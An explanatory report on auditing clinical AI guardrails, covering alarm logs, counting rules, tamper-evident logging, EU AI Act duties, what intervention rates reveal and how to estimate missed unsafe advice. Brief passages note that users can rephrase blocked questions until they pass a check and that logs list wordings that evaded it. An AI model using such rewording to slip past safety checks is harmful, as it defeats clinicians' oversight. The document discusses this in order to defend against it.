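The Bern model, BEACON, estimates the risk that a patient's circulation or breathing will fail and raises an alarm if the risk is high. Staff had noticed many alarms just after patients arrived, and 16.5% of all logged alarms did come in the first hour after admission. The hospital then stopped sending physicians the alarms from that hour, in effect adding a fixed-rule guardrail.

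The log also gave reason to think the rule would do little harm. In the first hour, the alarm rate was 16.4% per patient-hour in patients who later developed organ failure and 17.4% in those who remained stable, so an early alarm hardly distinguished the two groups. Doctors watch new patients closely anyway. But the rule will sometimes withhold a correct warning, and Noori and colleagues report no results from after the change. If the log continues to record withheld alarms, the hospital can look for patients who deteriorated after one.

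BEACON relies partly on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when circulation is poor. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. Its score could therefore fall and look reassuring just because nobody had tested the patient lately, and staff could not have seen this fault at the bedside.

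The developers had anticipated this problem. An earlier evaluation found only a minor effect, but it left out the times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when old results matter most. The log included those times. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the estimate for patients about to deteriorate is based on 72 people, and those who went a day without a test may have differed from the rest in other ways.

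A log that records only alarms could not have revealed the fault, because the evidence was low scores that raised no alarm. The tetanus trial kept such a log. It contains clinicians' opinions of the alerts, but no record of patients who deteriorated while their predicted probability stayed below 50%. The researchers would have to find those cases in other data.

The Bern log also shows why outcomes are hard to interpret. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms about circulation, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or the doctors may have been responding to the same decline that set off the alarms. A guardrail log is ambiguous in the same way when a doctor changes an order after the guardrail intervenes.

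A log of inputs can reveal changes unrelated to the model or the guardrail. Noori and colleagues describe a separate system at Clalit Health Services in Israel that monitored the inputs of a model predicting hospital admissions. In mid-2023 it detected a shift in the results of one blood test, which investigators traced to a testing kit Clalit had introduced that March. The effect on predictions was small, but a similar shift in creatinine results could move patients across a guardrail's threshold even if their kidney function had not changed.

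### Deciding what counts as one

Two hospitals with identical guardrails can report different intervention rates because they count different things. Suppose a guardrail checks 500 answers from 100 conversations with 80 patients. It stops ten answers, which belong to four conversations with two patients. It sends each of the ten back for repair twice, and both repairs fail. These invented figures produce four different rates:

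| Unit | Stopped | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| Conversation | 4 | 100 | 4.0% |
| Patient | 2 | 80 | 2.5% |
| Check, including repairs | 30 | 520 | 5.8% |

All four are correct but suit different purposes. The number of checks helps estimate computing costs, and the number of patients shows how widespread the problem is. For the intervention rate, it is usually best to group each original recommendation with its repairs and count them as one, which gives 2.0% in this example.

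Retries can make the count of interventions too high or too low. If the log treats each repair as a new recommendation, one persistent fault can be counted as three interventions. If a repair succeeds and the log keeps only the final draft, the intervention is not counted. A shared run identifier prevents both errors if the software passes it on with every attempt.

A session or patient identifier lets a reviewer see all of a doctor's attempts at the same question. A run identifier can't link them, because each attempt starts a new run. For example, a doctor whose question about enoxaparin is blocked may rephrase it and ask again. Three blocks may then reflect one clinical problem, and a release on the fourth attempt may mean that the doctor found wording that got past the check.

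The MedLog trials had similar problems. The San Diego system asked its language model each question seven times and took the majority answer, so the median patient had 63 records. The New York model made a prediction when someone booked an appointment and again every night in the week before it. The researchers analyzed only the last prediction before each appointment. In Bern, the software raised no new alarms for a set period after each alarm, and for longer if the patient remained at risk. There were fewer alarms than high scores, and these pauses probably partly explain why alarms were concentrated soon after admission.

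Large numbers of records can also make results look more certain than they are. The 223,840 records from Bern came from 212 patients, and successive predictions for one patient tend to be similar. Noori and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole patients. A hospital with 30 blocks in two patients should treat those blocks as evidence about two patients.

### Protecting the log

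A log of withheld recommendations contains text that the hospital has decided nobody should act on. It may include a mistaken cancer diagnosis or, if the guardrail blocked a draft for mixing up two patients, another patient's test results. Noori and colleagues call for the log to have the same protections as health records, including restricted access, pseudonymous identifiers and a record of who reads it.

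They also suggest storing references to clinical data instead of copies. For example, the advice that a doctor received can stay in the patient's record, with only a pointer in the log. This doesn't work for a withheld draft, which is not in the patient's record, so the hospital has to keep a copy elsewhere. It could store drafts in a separate encrypted archive and delete them earlier than the rest of the log, but reviewers would have to check whether the guardrail was right to stop each draft before it is deleted.

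Patients may want to see withheld drafts. Noori and colleagues want patients to be able to download MedLog records with their other health data. A hospital that allowed this would need to mark withheld drafts clearly, or a patient could mistake a blocked dose for a current instruction.

Detailed logs can also help an attacker. According to Noori and colleagues, large collections of inputs and outputs could let someone copy a model or reconstruct its prompts. A guardrail's log adds another risk because it lists wordings that passed the check alongside similar ones that failed.

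Someone inside the organisation might also alter the log after an accident. MedLog's interface is write-once, which means software can use it to add messages but not to change old ones, so a correction appears as a new message. An administrator with direct access to the database could still edit the log. A common defence is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, the hashes from that point on no longer match. The hospital also has to keep recent hashes somewhere the administrator can't reach, or the administrator could recalculate them all.

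Hashes can't reveal an entry that the software never sent. Noori and colleagues recommend that logging not delay care, so the software sends entries in the background, and some may get lost. A hospital can compare the number of logged checks with an independent count, such as the number of calls that passed through the gateway to the model. If the gateway handled 5,000 calls that needed a check and the log has 4,900, the hospital needs to explain the missing 100. A network fault may have lost the entries, or the requests may have bypassed the guardrail.

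People can also make the figures look better without altering any log entries. Noori and colleagues warn that once a hospital starts to judge systems by their logs, developers may narrow the definition of a reportable event. For instance, a team could stop counting successful repairs as interventions. The hospital should therefore set its definitions before it looks at the results and record the date of any change to them.

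### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Article 12, which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that such a system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
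- helping the provider, usually the developer, to monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer, such as a hospital, to monitor the system in use

The article lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, such as those that recognise people's faces at a distance. It doesn't mention guardrails, verdicts or withheld text, so a medical provider has to work out which events serve the three purposes.

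There is a strong case that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to include guardrail verdicts. A blocked recommendation for a double dose is direct evidence that the model can present a risk, but a log of final messages leaves it out. The requirement doesn't apply yet, so this reading is untested. Specialists also disagree about how much detail is enough. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, matches an ordinary log of model runs to all three purposes of the requirement. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, argues that when people and AI work together, logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough, because it misses the poor oversight, unclear roles and failed repairs that cause many serious failures. If that is right, the log should also record overrides and repair attempts.

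Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers. If a hospital adds its own guardrail to a vendor's model, the vendor may control the log of drafts while the hospital controls the log of verdicts. Reconstructing an intervention would then require both logs, with shared identifiers to match them. Logs kept for only six months may also be deleted before an injury comes to light and can be investigated.

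The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These products include medical devices, according to the law firm CMS.

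The duties for medical devices could still change before then. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a provisional agreement in May to limit the AI Act's requirements where medical device law already has similar ones. In September the TÜV association, which represents German testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a reform of medical device law could remove medical devices from the AI Act's rules. The association's members have a commercial interest in testing requirements, so its warning is not neutral.

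Noori and colleagues overstate the legal position in the United States when they argue that meeting the demands of two draft guidance documents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2025 would in practice require a log like MedLog. Draft guidance does not bind anyone, and one of the two documents is about AI that supports applications for drug approval. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (May 2026) still urged policymakers to consider requiring vendors to monitor their systems after deployment, and reported that most radiology AI in use lacked robust monitoring. An American hospital that wants its vendor to log guardrail verdicts would be wise to put the requirement in the contract.

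## What the intervention rate measures

If a guardrail logs every check, a hospital can calculate its intervention rate, the number of interventions divided by the number of recommendations checked. Software can do this without anyone reviewing a case, but without that review the rate is weak evidence about safety. It could be low because the model seldom gives unsafe advice or because the guardrail seldom detects it, and it could be high because of dangerous advice or false alarms.

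### Three unknowns in one number

Suppose a guardrail with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% checks 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are unsafe. On average it will stop 9 of the 10 unsafe recommendations and 49.5 of the 990 safe ones. That makes 58.5 interventions, a rate of 5.85%. The same calculation works for any guardrail:

intervention rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

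The first product is the share of all recommendations that are unsafe and stopped, and the second is the share that are safe and stopped. The log contains only their sum, and many combinations of the three unknowns give the same sum. These three systems are hypothetical:

| | Original system | Same guardrail, safer model | Weaker guardrail, riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 0.1% | 5% |
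| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 3.53% |
| **Intervention rate** | **5.85%** | **5.09%** | **5.85%** |
| Unsafe recommendations released, per 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 25 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.4% | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Replacing the model with one that is ten times safer lowers the intervention rate by only about an eighth. Most of the original interventions were false alarms, and the safer model produces just as many of those. The riskier system has the same intervention rate as the original but lets 25 times as many unsafe recommendations reach the doctor.

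Reviewing the stopped cases would not correct this impression and might strengthen it. In the riskier system, 43% of the stops are justified, compared with 15% in the original, so a pharmacist who saw only stopped recommendations would probably prefer the riskier system.

A guardrail that intervenes in 5.85% of cases can have stopped at most 58.5 unsafe recommendations per 1,000 cases. This intervention rate is a weighted average of the guardrail's sensitivity and false-positive rate, so it lies between them. If the guardrail does better than chance, its false-positive rate is at most 5.85%, but its sensitivity could be anywhere from 5.85% to 100%.

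A hospital that has measured the sensitivity and false-positive rate in a separate test can rearrange the formula to estimate the base rate:

base rate = (intervention rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the original system this gives (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 1%. But when unsafe recommendations are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, which few hospitals will know to within half a percentage point. If the true false-positive rate is 4% instead of 5%, the base rate is 2.2%. If it is 5.5%, the base rate is 0.4%, and above 5.85% the formula gives an impossible negative number.

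Intervention rates on benchmarks are also a poor guide to practice, because unsafe cases are rare in practice. Slightly over half of the queries that Li and colleagues used to test general safety filters were high-risk. At the false-positive rates in the study's appendix (6.4% for Llama Guard and 1.3% for ShieldGemma), the two filters would block similar shares of these queries, about 55% and 52%. If only one query in 1,000 were high-risk, as might happen in a hospital, they would block about 6.5% and 1.4%. Llama Guard would then block between four and five times as many queries as ShieldGemma, and almost all of the extra ones would be harmless. The study's main table gives higher false-positive rates, which would bring the two figures closer together, at 7.5% and 5.4%.

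### The same patients, 217 alerts or 913

Real messages can show the same effect if someone judges every message independently of the tools. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations of triage tools on 2,000 text messages from patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio. The patients had Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians, who did not see the tools' predictions, decided whether each message described a hazard, such as a cardiac or obstetric problem. They found 165 hazards, or 82.5 per 1,000 messages.

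These are triage tools that read patients' messages and flag the ones a clinician should look at. Unlike output guardrails, they don't inspect or withhold a model's advice. The formula still applies, because each message is either hazardous or harmless, and the tool either flags it or passes it.

The table gives results per 1,000 messages for seven of the configurations. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how many hazards a tool would have caught by flagging the same number of messages at random.

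| Tool | Alerts | Hazards caught | Caught by random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Keyword rules | 21 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 143 | 24.5 | 12 |
| ActionHead | 217 | 35 | 18 |
| XGBoost | 289 | 35 | 24 |
| Logistic regression | 913 | 80 | 75 |
| Reinforcement-learning controller | 914 | 77 | 75 |

Both models were tested on messages that contained 82.5 hazards per 1,000. ActionHead, a classifier that recommends one of eight actions from self-care to emergency services, raised 217 alerts per 1,000 messages and caught 35 of the hazards. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model that here used the words in each message, raised 913 alerts and caught 80. A clinic that switched from ActionHead to logistic regression would have had about four times as many alerts with the same patients.

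Logistic regression had a sensitivity of 97%, against 42% for ActionHead, but mainly because it flagged almost everything. Random flagging at the same rate would have caught about 75 hazards. ActionHead missed more than half of the hazards but found about twice as many as chance would have. The better choice depends on whether clinicians can read nine out of ten messages. The number of alerts alone doesn't show that ActionHead was better at distinguishing hazards from other messages.

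A guardrail that intervenes more often does not always catch more hazards. XGBoost, a classifier built from many small decision trees, caught the same number of hazards as ActionHead but raised a third more alerts.

The intervention rate can depend heavily on a controller's settings. Basu and colleagues ran the controller at the bottom of the table with two different settings, and it flagged 10 of the 2,000 messages with one and 1,828 with the other. Its AUROC was 56% both times, barely better than guessing. The setting that produced only 10 alerts caught 4 of the 165 hazards, even though the researchers had tuned it for high sensitivity on a separate set of messages.

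### Why the rate rises or falls

A hospital might accept that the level of its intervention rate is hard to interpret and follow the trend instead. Comparing a system with its own past does remove some differences between hospitals, but the same three unknowns can all move over time. The fall from 5.85% to 5.09% in the hypothetical example came from a safer model. Each of these changes to the original system would produce the same fall:

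- The guardrail's sensitivity drops from 90% to 13.5%, perhaps because a new model phrases its advice differently. Unsafe recommendations released rise from 1 to about 8.7 per 1,000.
- The false-positive rate drops from 5% to 4.23%. Doctors see fewer interruptions, and just as many unsafe recommendations get through.
- The hospital stops counting 13% of its interventions, such as some of the successful repairs. Only the report has changed.

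The most obvious cause of a shift in the intervention rate is a new version of the model or the guardrail. A new model may give more dangerous advice, or it may only format its answers in a way that breaks a rule. A lower threshold raises the rate. In the CareGuardAI experiment, the block rate ranged from 0.5% to 61% depending on which parts were in use.

A change in patient mix can change the intervention rate even when the software stays the same. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusions in a neonatal intensive care unit. Alerts clustered around particular patients and drugs, and 17% of the infusions produced most of the alerts. A few more babies on those drugs could therefore noticeably raise the unit's alert rate, even if the staff made no more mistakes than usual.

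A change in the patient population can alter a tool's sensitivity as well as the base rate. Basu and colleagues also tested their tools on 41 physician-written scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 81.5% of the hazards in these scenarios but only 29.7% of those in real patient messages. GPT-5.5 detected 85.2% and 32.1%, respectively. The patients' messages were simpler and far more colloquial than the physicians' scenarios. If a hospital opened its chatbot to patients who write differently, the intervention rate could fall because the guardrail detected a smaller share of the hazards in their messages.

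The rate also depends on users, and sometimes a few of them account for much of it. According to *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 584 prescribers triggered 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function over three years, and 40 of the prescribers accounted for almost half. If several of those 40 retired or moved to another clinic, the number of alerts could drop sharply. The figures don't show whether they prescribed less carefully or treated more people with kidney disease. Users of an AI system can also learn which wordings the guardrail blocks and avoid them, which can lower the rate whether or not the final recommendations are safer.

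Finally, the counting rule may have changed, which can make a large difference to the rate. For infusion pumps, Souza and colleagues report an average of 33.3 alerts per 100 infusions, but 20.3 of these are warnings that a nurse has changed the speed of a running infusion by more than a set percentage. Nurses often do this deliberately to adjust the dose to the patient's response. A hospital that counted only breaches of a dose limit would report 13.1 alerts per 100 infusions from the same pumps.

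The difference can be even larger when people define an error by policy. *‘Smart’ intravenous pumps* (Franklin, 2016) discusses a study at ten US hospitals in which observers found one or more errors in 60% of 1,164 infusions. That figure includes breaches of procedure, such as a discontinued infusion that was still connected to the pump. Only five of the errors were potentially harmful, and counting only those would lower the rate to 0.4%. Franklin adds that a hospital with more requirements for its infusion labels gives staff more ways to break them. Likewise, a guardrail with more rules can intervene in more situations, so its intervention rate may rise whenever a safety review adds a rule.

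### What the rate can show

The intervention rate is a good measure of workload, whatever the reason for the interventions. At a rate of 5.85%, a guardrail that checks 2,000 recommendations a day intervenes 117 times. If it escalates every case, clinicians have 117 to review, and a false alarm can take as long as a real danger.

Independent labels let researchers estimate how many more hazards extra reviews would catch. Basu and colleagues describe two ways of running their tools with clinician review. One sends 729 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician and misses 12 hazards. The other sends 878 and misses 5. The second requires 149 more reviews per 1,000 messages and finds 7 more hazards, or about 21 extra reviews for each additional hazard. Many clinics would accept that extra work for emergencies if they had the staff. The researchers counted alerts but did not measure how long the reviews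 would take or how accurate tired reviewers would be.

Sudden changes in the rate can expose technical faults. A rate that falls to zero overnight probably means the guardrail has stopped running or its verdicts no longer reach the log. If the laboratory feed fails, a rule that escalates every dose recommendation that lacks a kidney result will escalate nearly all recommendations for the drugs it covers, while a rule without that provision will stop intervening. A hospital can set an automatic alarm for sudden rises and falls and respond within hours, long before a clinical review could find the problem.

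Smaller shifts need a comparison with ordinary random variation. With 1,000 recommendations a day and a rate of 5.85%, the number of interventions has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.0585 × 0.9415), or about 7.4. On roughly 95% of days the count will therefore be between 44 and 73, even if nothing has changed. The model that is ten times safer would average 51, well within that range, so nobody could detect the improvement from a single day. Over 30 days the expected totals are about 1,755 and 1,526, a difference of more than five standard deviations. (This assumes that the recommendations are independent. Real counts vary more, because one difficult patient can produce a run of interventions.)

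When a month of data shows that something changed, the hospital can look for the cause by running last month's version of the guardrail on this month's recommendations. If the old version also blocks more than it did last month, the recommendations have probably changed. If it doesn't, the update to the guardrail is the more likely cause. Splitting the counts by rule, ward and user would show whether the rise comes from a single badly written rule or a few heavy users. A clinician would still need to read a sample of the cases to judge whether care had become more dangerous.

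### From blocks to harms averted

A block prevents harm only if the recommendation was unsafe, someone would have acted on it, and that action would have injured the patient. A hospital or vendor that wants to show the value of its guardrail may count every block as a harm prevented, but that count is too high because each of these conditions is unmet for some blocks.

Take 1,000 blocks from the original hypothetical system, which has a positive predictive value of 15.4%:

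1. About 154 of the blocked recommendations were unsafe. The other 846 were false alarms.
2. If doctors would have acted on 40% of the unsafe ones, about 62 would have affected treatment. The doctors would have rejected the rest.
3. If 5% of those treatments would have caused harm, the guardrail averted about three harms.

The 40% and 5% are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the three percentages were 10%, 20% and 1%, the 1,000 blocks would have averted 0.2 harms. At 30%, 60% and 10%, they would have averted 18. The log is consistent with both sets of percentages, so a vendor could defend either.

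The positive predictive value of 15.4% is not especially low compared with that of older drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a system that raised alerts on 10.5% of 374,133 medication orders. Reviewers checked 382 of the alerts against patients' records and found 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher.

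Any harm caused by the false alarms must be subtracted from the total harm averted. If delaying or withholding good advice injured just four of the 846 patients affected, the guardrail would have done more harm than it averted, assuming injuries of similar severity. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can also get into the habit of overriding false alarms and so overlook alerts that could prevent harm.

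Even a correct estimate of averted harm would be a poor way to compare systems, because a more dangerous system can avert more harm. Under the same assumptions, 1,000 blocks by the weaker guardrail on the riskier model would avert between eight and nine harms, nearly three times as many as in the original system. But that guardrail misses as many unsafe recommendations as it stops, so another eight or nine harms would reach patients, compared with about a third of one harm in the original system.

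Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) estimated how many injuries drug alerts had prevented, using 279,476 prescriptions that triggered an alert in Massachusetts in the first half of 2006. An expert panel reviewed a sample of common drug interaction alerts and estimated how likely and how severe an injury would be in each case. The panel's estimates implied that the alerts had prevented 402 drug injuries, of which 228 were minor and 49 potentially serious, and perhaps three deaths.

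According to the study, that is 331 alerts for each injury prevented, or about three injuries prevented per 1,000 alerts. The match with the hypothetical guardrail is a coincidence, but both rates are far below one harm prevented per intervention. The estimate of 402 injuries prevented is also very uncertain, with an interquartile range of 133 to 846. Nobody could check the panel's estimates against events, because the injuries did not happen.

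### Infusion pumps and overridden alerts

Hospitals have counted intercepted errors for decades, mainly with infusion pumps that compare each dose with preset limits. In one neonatal unit, the pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard limit, including some doses 7 to 29 times the maximum. Staff also reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after a warning they could have overridden. A dose 29 times the maximum would probably often harm a newborn, so the pumps very probably prevented some injuries.

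Other reports draw conclusions that the counts can't support. *Impact of implementing smart infusion pumps in a pediatric intensive care unit* describes 92 programming errors that pumps intercepted in 17 months. The researchers judged that 49% of them could have had moderate, serious or catastrophic consequences, and concluded that the pumps had improved patient safety. But these ratings don't measure how likely the errors were to have those consequences. Staff also used the safety software for only 78% of infusions, so the count excludes any errors in the rest.

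*The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review, cites a study in an adult intensive care unit where smart pumps prevented 1,136 errors over two years and could have avoided at least 300 adverse events. This implies that roughly one in four intercepted errors would have led to an adverse event. For unsafe recommendations in the hypothetical guardrail, the figure is only 2% (40% of 5%). The higher figure may be reasonable for powerful drugs that go straight into a vein with no doctor left to reject the dose, but applying it to a chatbot's recommendations would be a mistake.

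The way pumps record a "good catch" inflates the count further. Souza and colleagues use this term for an alert that leads a nurse to reprogram the pump, and they found about three per 100 infusions. But 68% of these were attempts to exceed a hard limit, which were counted automatically. Nurses could then run the pump outside its drug library, so some patients may still have received the original dose. The researchers acknowledge that they can't determine from their data whether the original settings would have harmed anyone.

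The hospitals in that study recorded between 1.4 and 10.6 good catches per 100 infusions. The highest rate could reflect well-chosen limits, careless programming, or limits so tight that nurses had to reprogram acceptable infusions. The same three explanations would apply to a difference in intervention rates between two hospitals' guardrails.

Overrides are harder to interpret than reprogramming, which at least shows that someone changed course, because doctors can override correct alerts as well as false alarms. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The low end comes from the study of kidney alerts, in which doctors overrode 78.2% of the alerts and only 85 of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate. Counting every override as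 a false alarm would have made most of these alerts look useless, even though the doctor should have heeded the alert in most of the sampled cases.

Counts of accepted alerts can also understate the benefit, because an alert can help even if the prescription goes ahead unchanged. Weingart, Simchowitz and Shiman (2009) surveyed clinicians and found that 63% had responded to alerts in the previous month in some way other than stopping or changing the prescription. For example, a doctor might keep both drugs and warn the patient about bleeding, but the pharmacy's data would show only an ignored alert.

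For patients, the intervention rate matters less than how many injuries involve errors the check can detect. For *Programmable Infusion Pumps in ICUs* (2008), Nuckols, Bower and colleagues reviewed the records of 4,604 critically ill adults treated at two hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced pumps with dose limits. They identified 100 preventable injuries from intravenous drugs. Only four involved an error that the pumps' limits addressed, two before the new pumps arrived and two after. Failures to respond when a problem appeared contributed to 45% of the injuries, and failures to monitor the patient contributed to 37%.

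A survey of infusions by Husch and colleagues, which *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites, had a similar result. It found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug, and the researchers estimated that pumps with dose limits but no links to other systems would have prevented one of these errors. A pump can therefore intercept thousands of settings while most preventable injuries continue. The same could happen with a guardrail that checks doses if the model's serious mistakes were mostly missed diagnoses.

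Years of counting interceptions had not settled whether smart pumps prevent harm, and reviewers of the wider evidence disagreed. Ohashi, Dalleur and Dykes (2014), in *Benefits and risks of using smart pumps to reduce medication error rates*, found evidence that the pumps can prevent both medication errors and injuries. Franklin, who cites their review, considered the evidence inconclusive and noted how little anyone knew about the errors that still occurred.

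### Learning from intercepted errors

Intercepted errors are still worth collecting, even though they don't prove that a system is safe, because each one records the details of a mistake before it harms a patient. In the paediatric unit, 84% of the intercepted errors involved four groups of drugs: painkillers, anti-infectives, sedatives and drugs that strengthen the heartbeat. A hospital can use that list to decide which drug settings to simplify and which staff training to improve. Similarly, if a guardrail's log shows that the model repeatedly recommends the normal enoxaparin schedule for patients with failing kidneys, the developers can correct the model or its instructions.

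Clinicians' overrides can also show how to improve a check. In the kidney study, most of the appropriate overrides were for patients whose kidney function had dipped below the limit only temporarily or was fluctuating around it. A hospital could include earlier results in the rule, but it would have to make sure this didn't delay warnings about kidneys that were really failing.

For this kind of learning, one well-described case can be more useful than a precise rate. It doesn't matter much whether the hospital found the enoxaparin error 9 times or 14. But intercepted doses show only mistakes that a check already recognises. They would not include failures to monitor a patient, which contributed to more than a third of the injuries in the intensive care study.

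Acting on the lessons can also lower the intervention rate, which can look like failure. In the Massachusetts estimate, about 10% of the alerts accounted for 60% of the injuries prevented, and Weingart and colleagues recommended suppressing low-value alerts. A hospital that kept only the most useful 10% would report about 90% fewer alerts and retain more than half of the estimated benefit. Whether the change was worthwhile would depend on the other 40% of the injuries and on how much more attention doctors paid to the remaining alerts.

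## Estimating what the guardrail missed

A guardrail releases any recommendation it doesn't flag as unsafe, so its log can't show which of the released recommendations were unsafe. To estimate how many unsafe ones got through, a hospital has to have clinicians independently judge a random sample of released recommendations.

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have the same problem, which they call verification bias. It arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a study that gives the definitive test only to patients with a positive first result will overestimate the first test's sensitivity, because the cases it missed are never found. Similarly, a hospital that reviews only blocked recommendations will find no misses, so its guardrail will seem to have a sensitivity of 100%.

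User complaints are a poor substitute for a sample of the recommendations the guardrail allowed. A doctor who follows a recommendation for a double dose of enoxaparin without noticing the error won't report it.

### A month of reviews

Suppose a guardrail that can only block or release checks 10,000 recommendations in a month. Clinicians then review random samples of both groups. All the figures are invented:

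| | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 600 | 9,400 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 400 |
| Unsafe among those reviewed | 40 | 2 |
| Recommendations that each reviewed case represents | 3 | 23.5 |
| **Estimated unsafe in the whole group** | **120** | **47** |

The clinicians reviewed one in three blocks, so each reviewed block represents three. They reviewed a much smaller share of releases, so each reviewed release represents 23.5. They found 40 unsafe recommendations among the blocks and two among the releases, which scale up to 120 and 47. The guardrail therefore stopped about 120 of 167 unsafe recommendations that month, a sensitivity of 72%. The raw counts would have given 40 out of 42, or 95%, because they don't account for the difference in review rates.

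The same estimates also give the measures that can't be separated using the intervention rate (here 6%) alone. The base rate is about 1.7%, the positive predictive value is 20% and the false-positive rate is 4.9%. The missed unsafe rate (unsafe releases divided by all recommendations checked) is 0.47%.

Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes it as multiplying each count by the inverse of the share of cases that were verified. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing* applies it to cervical cancer screening in Andhra Pradesh, India. Only 670 of the 2,331 women had biopsy results, so the researchers weighted those 670 to represent the whole group, with a separate weight for each of the eight possible combinations of results on three screening tests.

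The weights work only if every recommendation had a known chance of review. If clinicians choose which released recommendations to review by how interesting they look, there is no way to know how many others each one represents.

### How much depends on two cases

The estimate of 47 missed recommendations is based on just two cases that clinicians found in their review. If they had found three, the estimate would have been about 70 and the sensitivity 63%, and if they had found one, the sensitivity would have been 84%.

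The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 400 is about 0.06% to 1.8%, or 6 to 168 missed recommendations. If the guardrail stopped 120 unsafe recommendations, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 42% to 95%. The full uncertainty is larger, because the 120 is also an estimate from a sample.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more among releases than among blocks because so few releases are unsafe. A clinician who wrongly rejects one safe recommendation in 200 would, on average, report two unsafe ones in a sample of 400 that contained none. Every release that a reviewer calls unsafe is therefore worth a second opinion. A second opinion on some of the others would also help, because reviewers can miss real faults.

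Statistical corrections can't make up for a shortage of missed cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that standard corrections have problems when the data contain few false negatives. In one of its examples, researchers had verified only 97 of 6,745 people with negative tests. The study suggests planning in advance to verify a random sample of negatives large enough to contain an adequate number of missed cases. In a diagnostic study, this can mean putting healthy people through an unnecessary and sometimes risky procedure, whereas reviewing a recommendation that the guardrail released mainly takes a clinician's time.

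At five minutes per case, 400 reviews take about 33 hours. If reviewers checked 4,000 releases and found 20 unsafe, the range would narrow to roughly 30 to 70 missed recommendations, but the reviews would take more than 330 hours. A hospital could spread them over ten months and combine the results, as long as the model, the guardrail and the mix of patients stayed much the same.

The hospital could also sample some releases more heavily than others. Suppose 400 of the 9,400 releases scored just below the threshold for a block. The hospital might review 200 of these and 200 of the other 9,000. Each reviewed case in the first group would represent two releases, so six unsafe cases would add 12 to the estimate, while a single unsafe case in the second group would add 45. Sampling near the threshold is a good way to find errors to learn from, but it does little to improve the estimate of the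 total if most misses scored far below the threshold.

For a new system, the hospital can review everything at first and cut back later. Utah chose this approach for a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians are to review the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards.

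TechTarget reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, so they disagreed with a renewal in about 6.5% of all cases. A log that recorded only whether the system escalated would have listed those cases as routine renewals. The renewals they disagreed with were not necessarily dangerous, and the physicians may have been inclined to agree with a recommendation they had already seen. They also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Utah has since begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

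### What the Duke physician could judge

In the invented month, the reviewers read every original recommendation, including those the guardrail had blocked. In the Duke test with Llama 3.1 70B, Wu and colleagues gave the physician who reviewed 50 cases the patient's details, the task and the final output. In the 20 intercepted cases, that output was only the deferral message, so the physician did not see the original recommendation.

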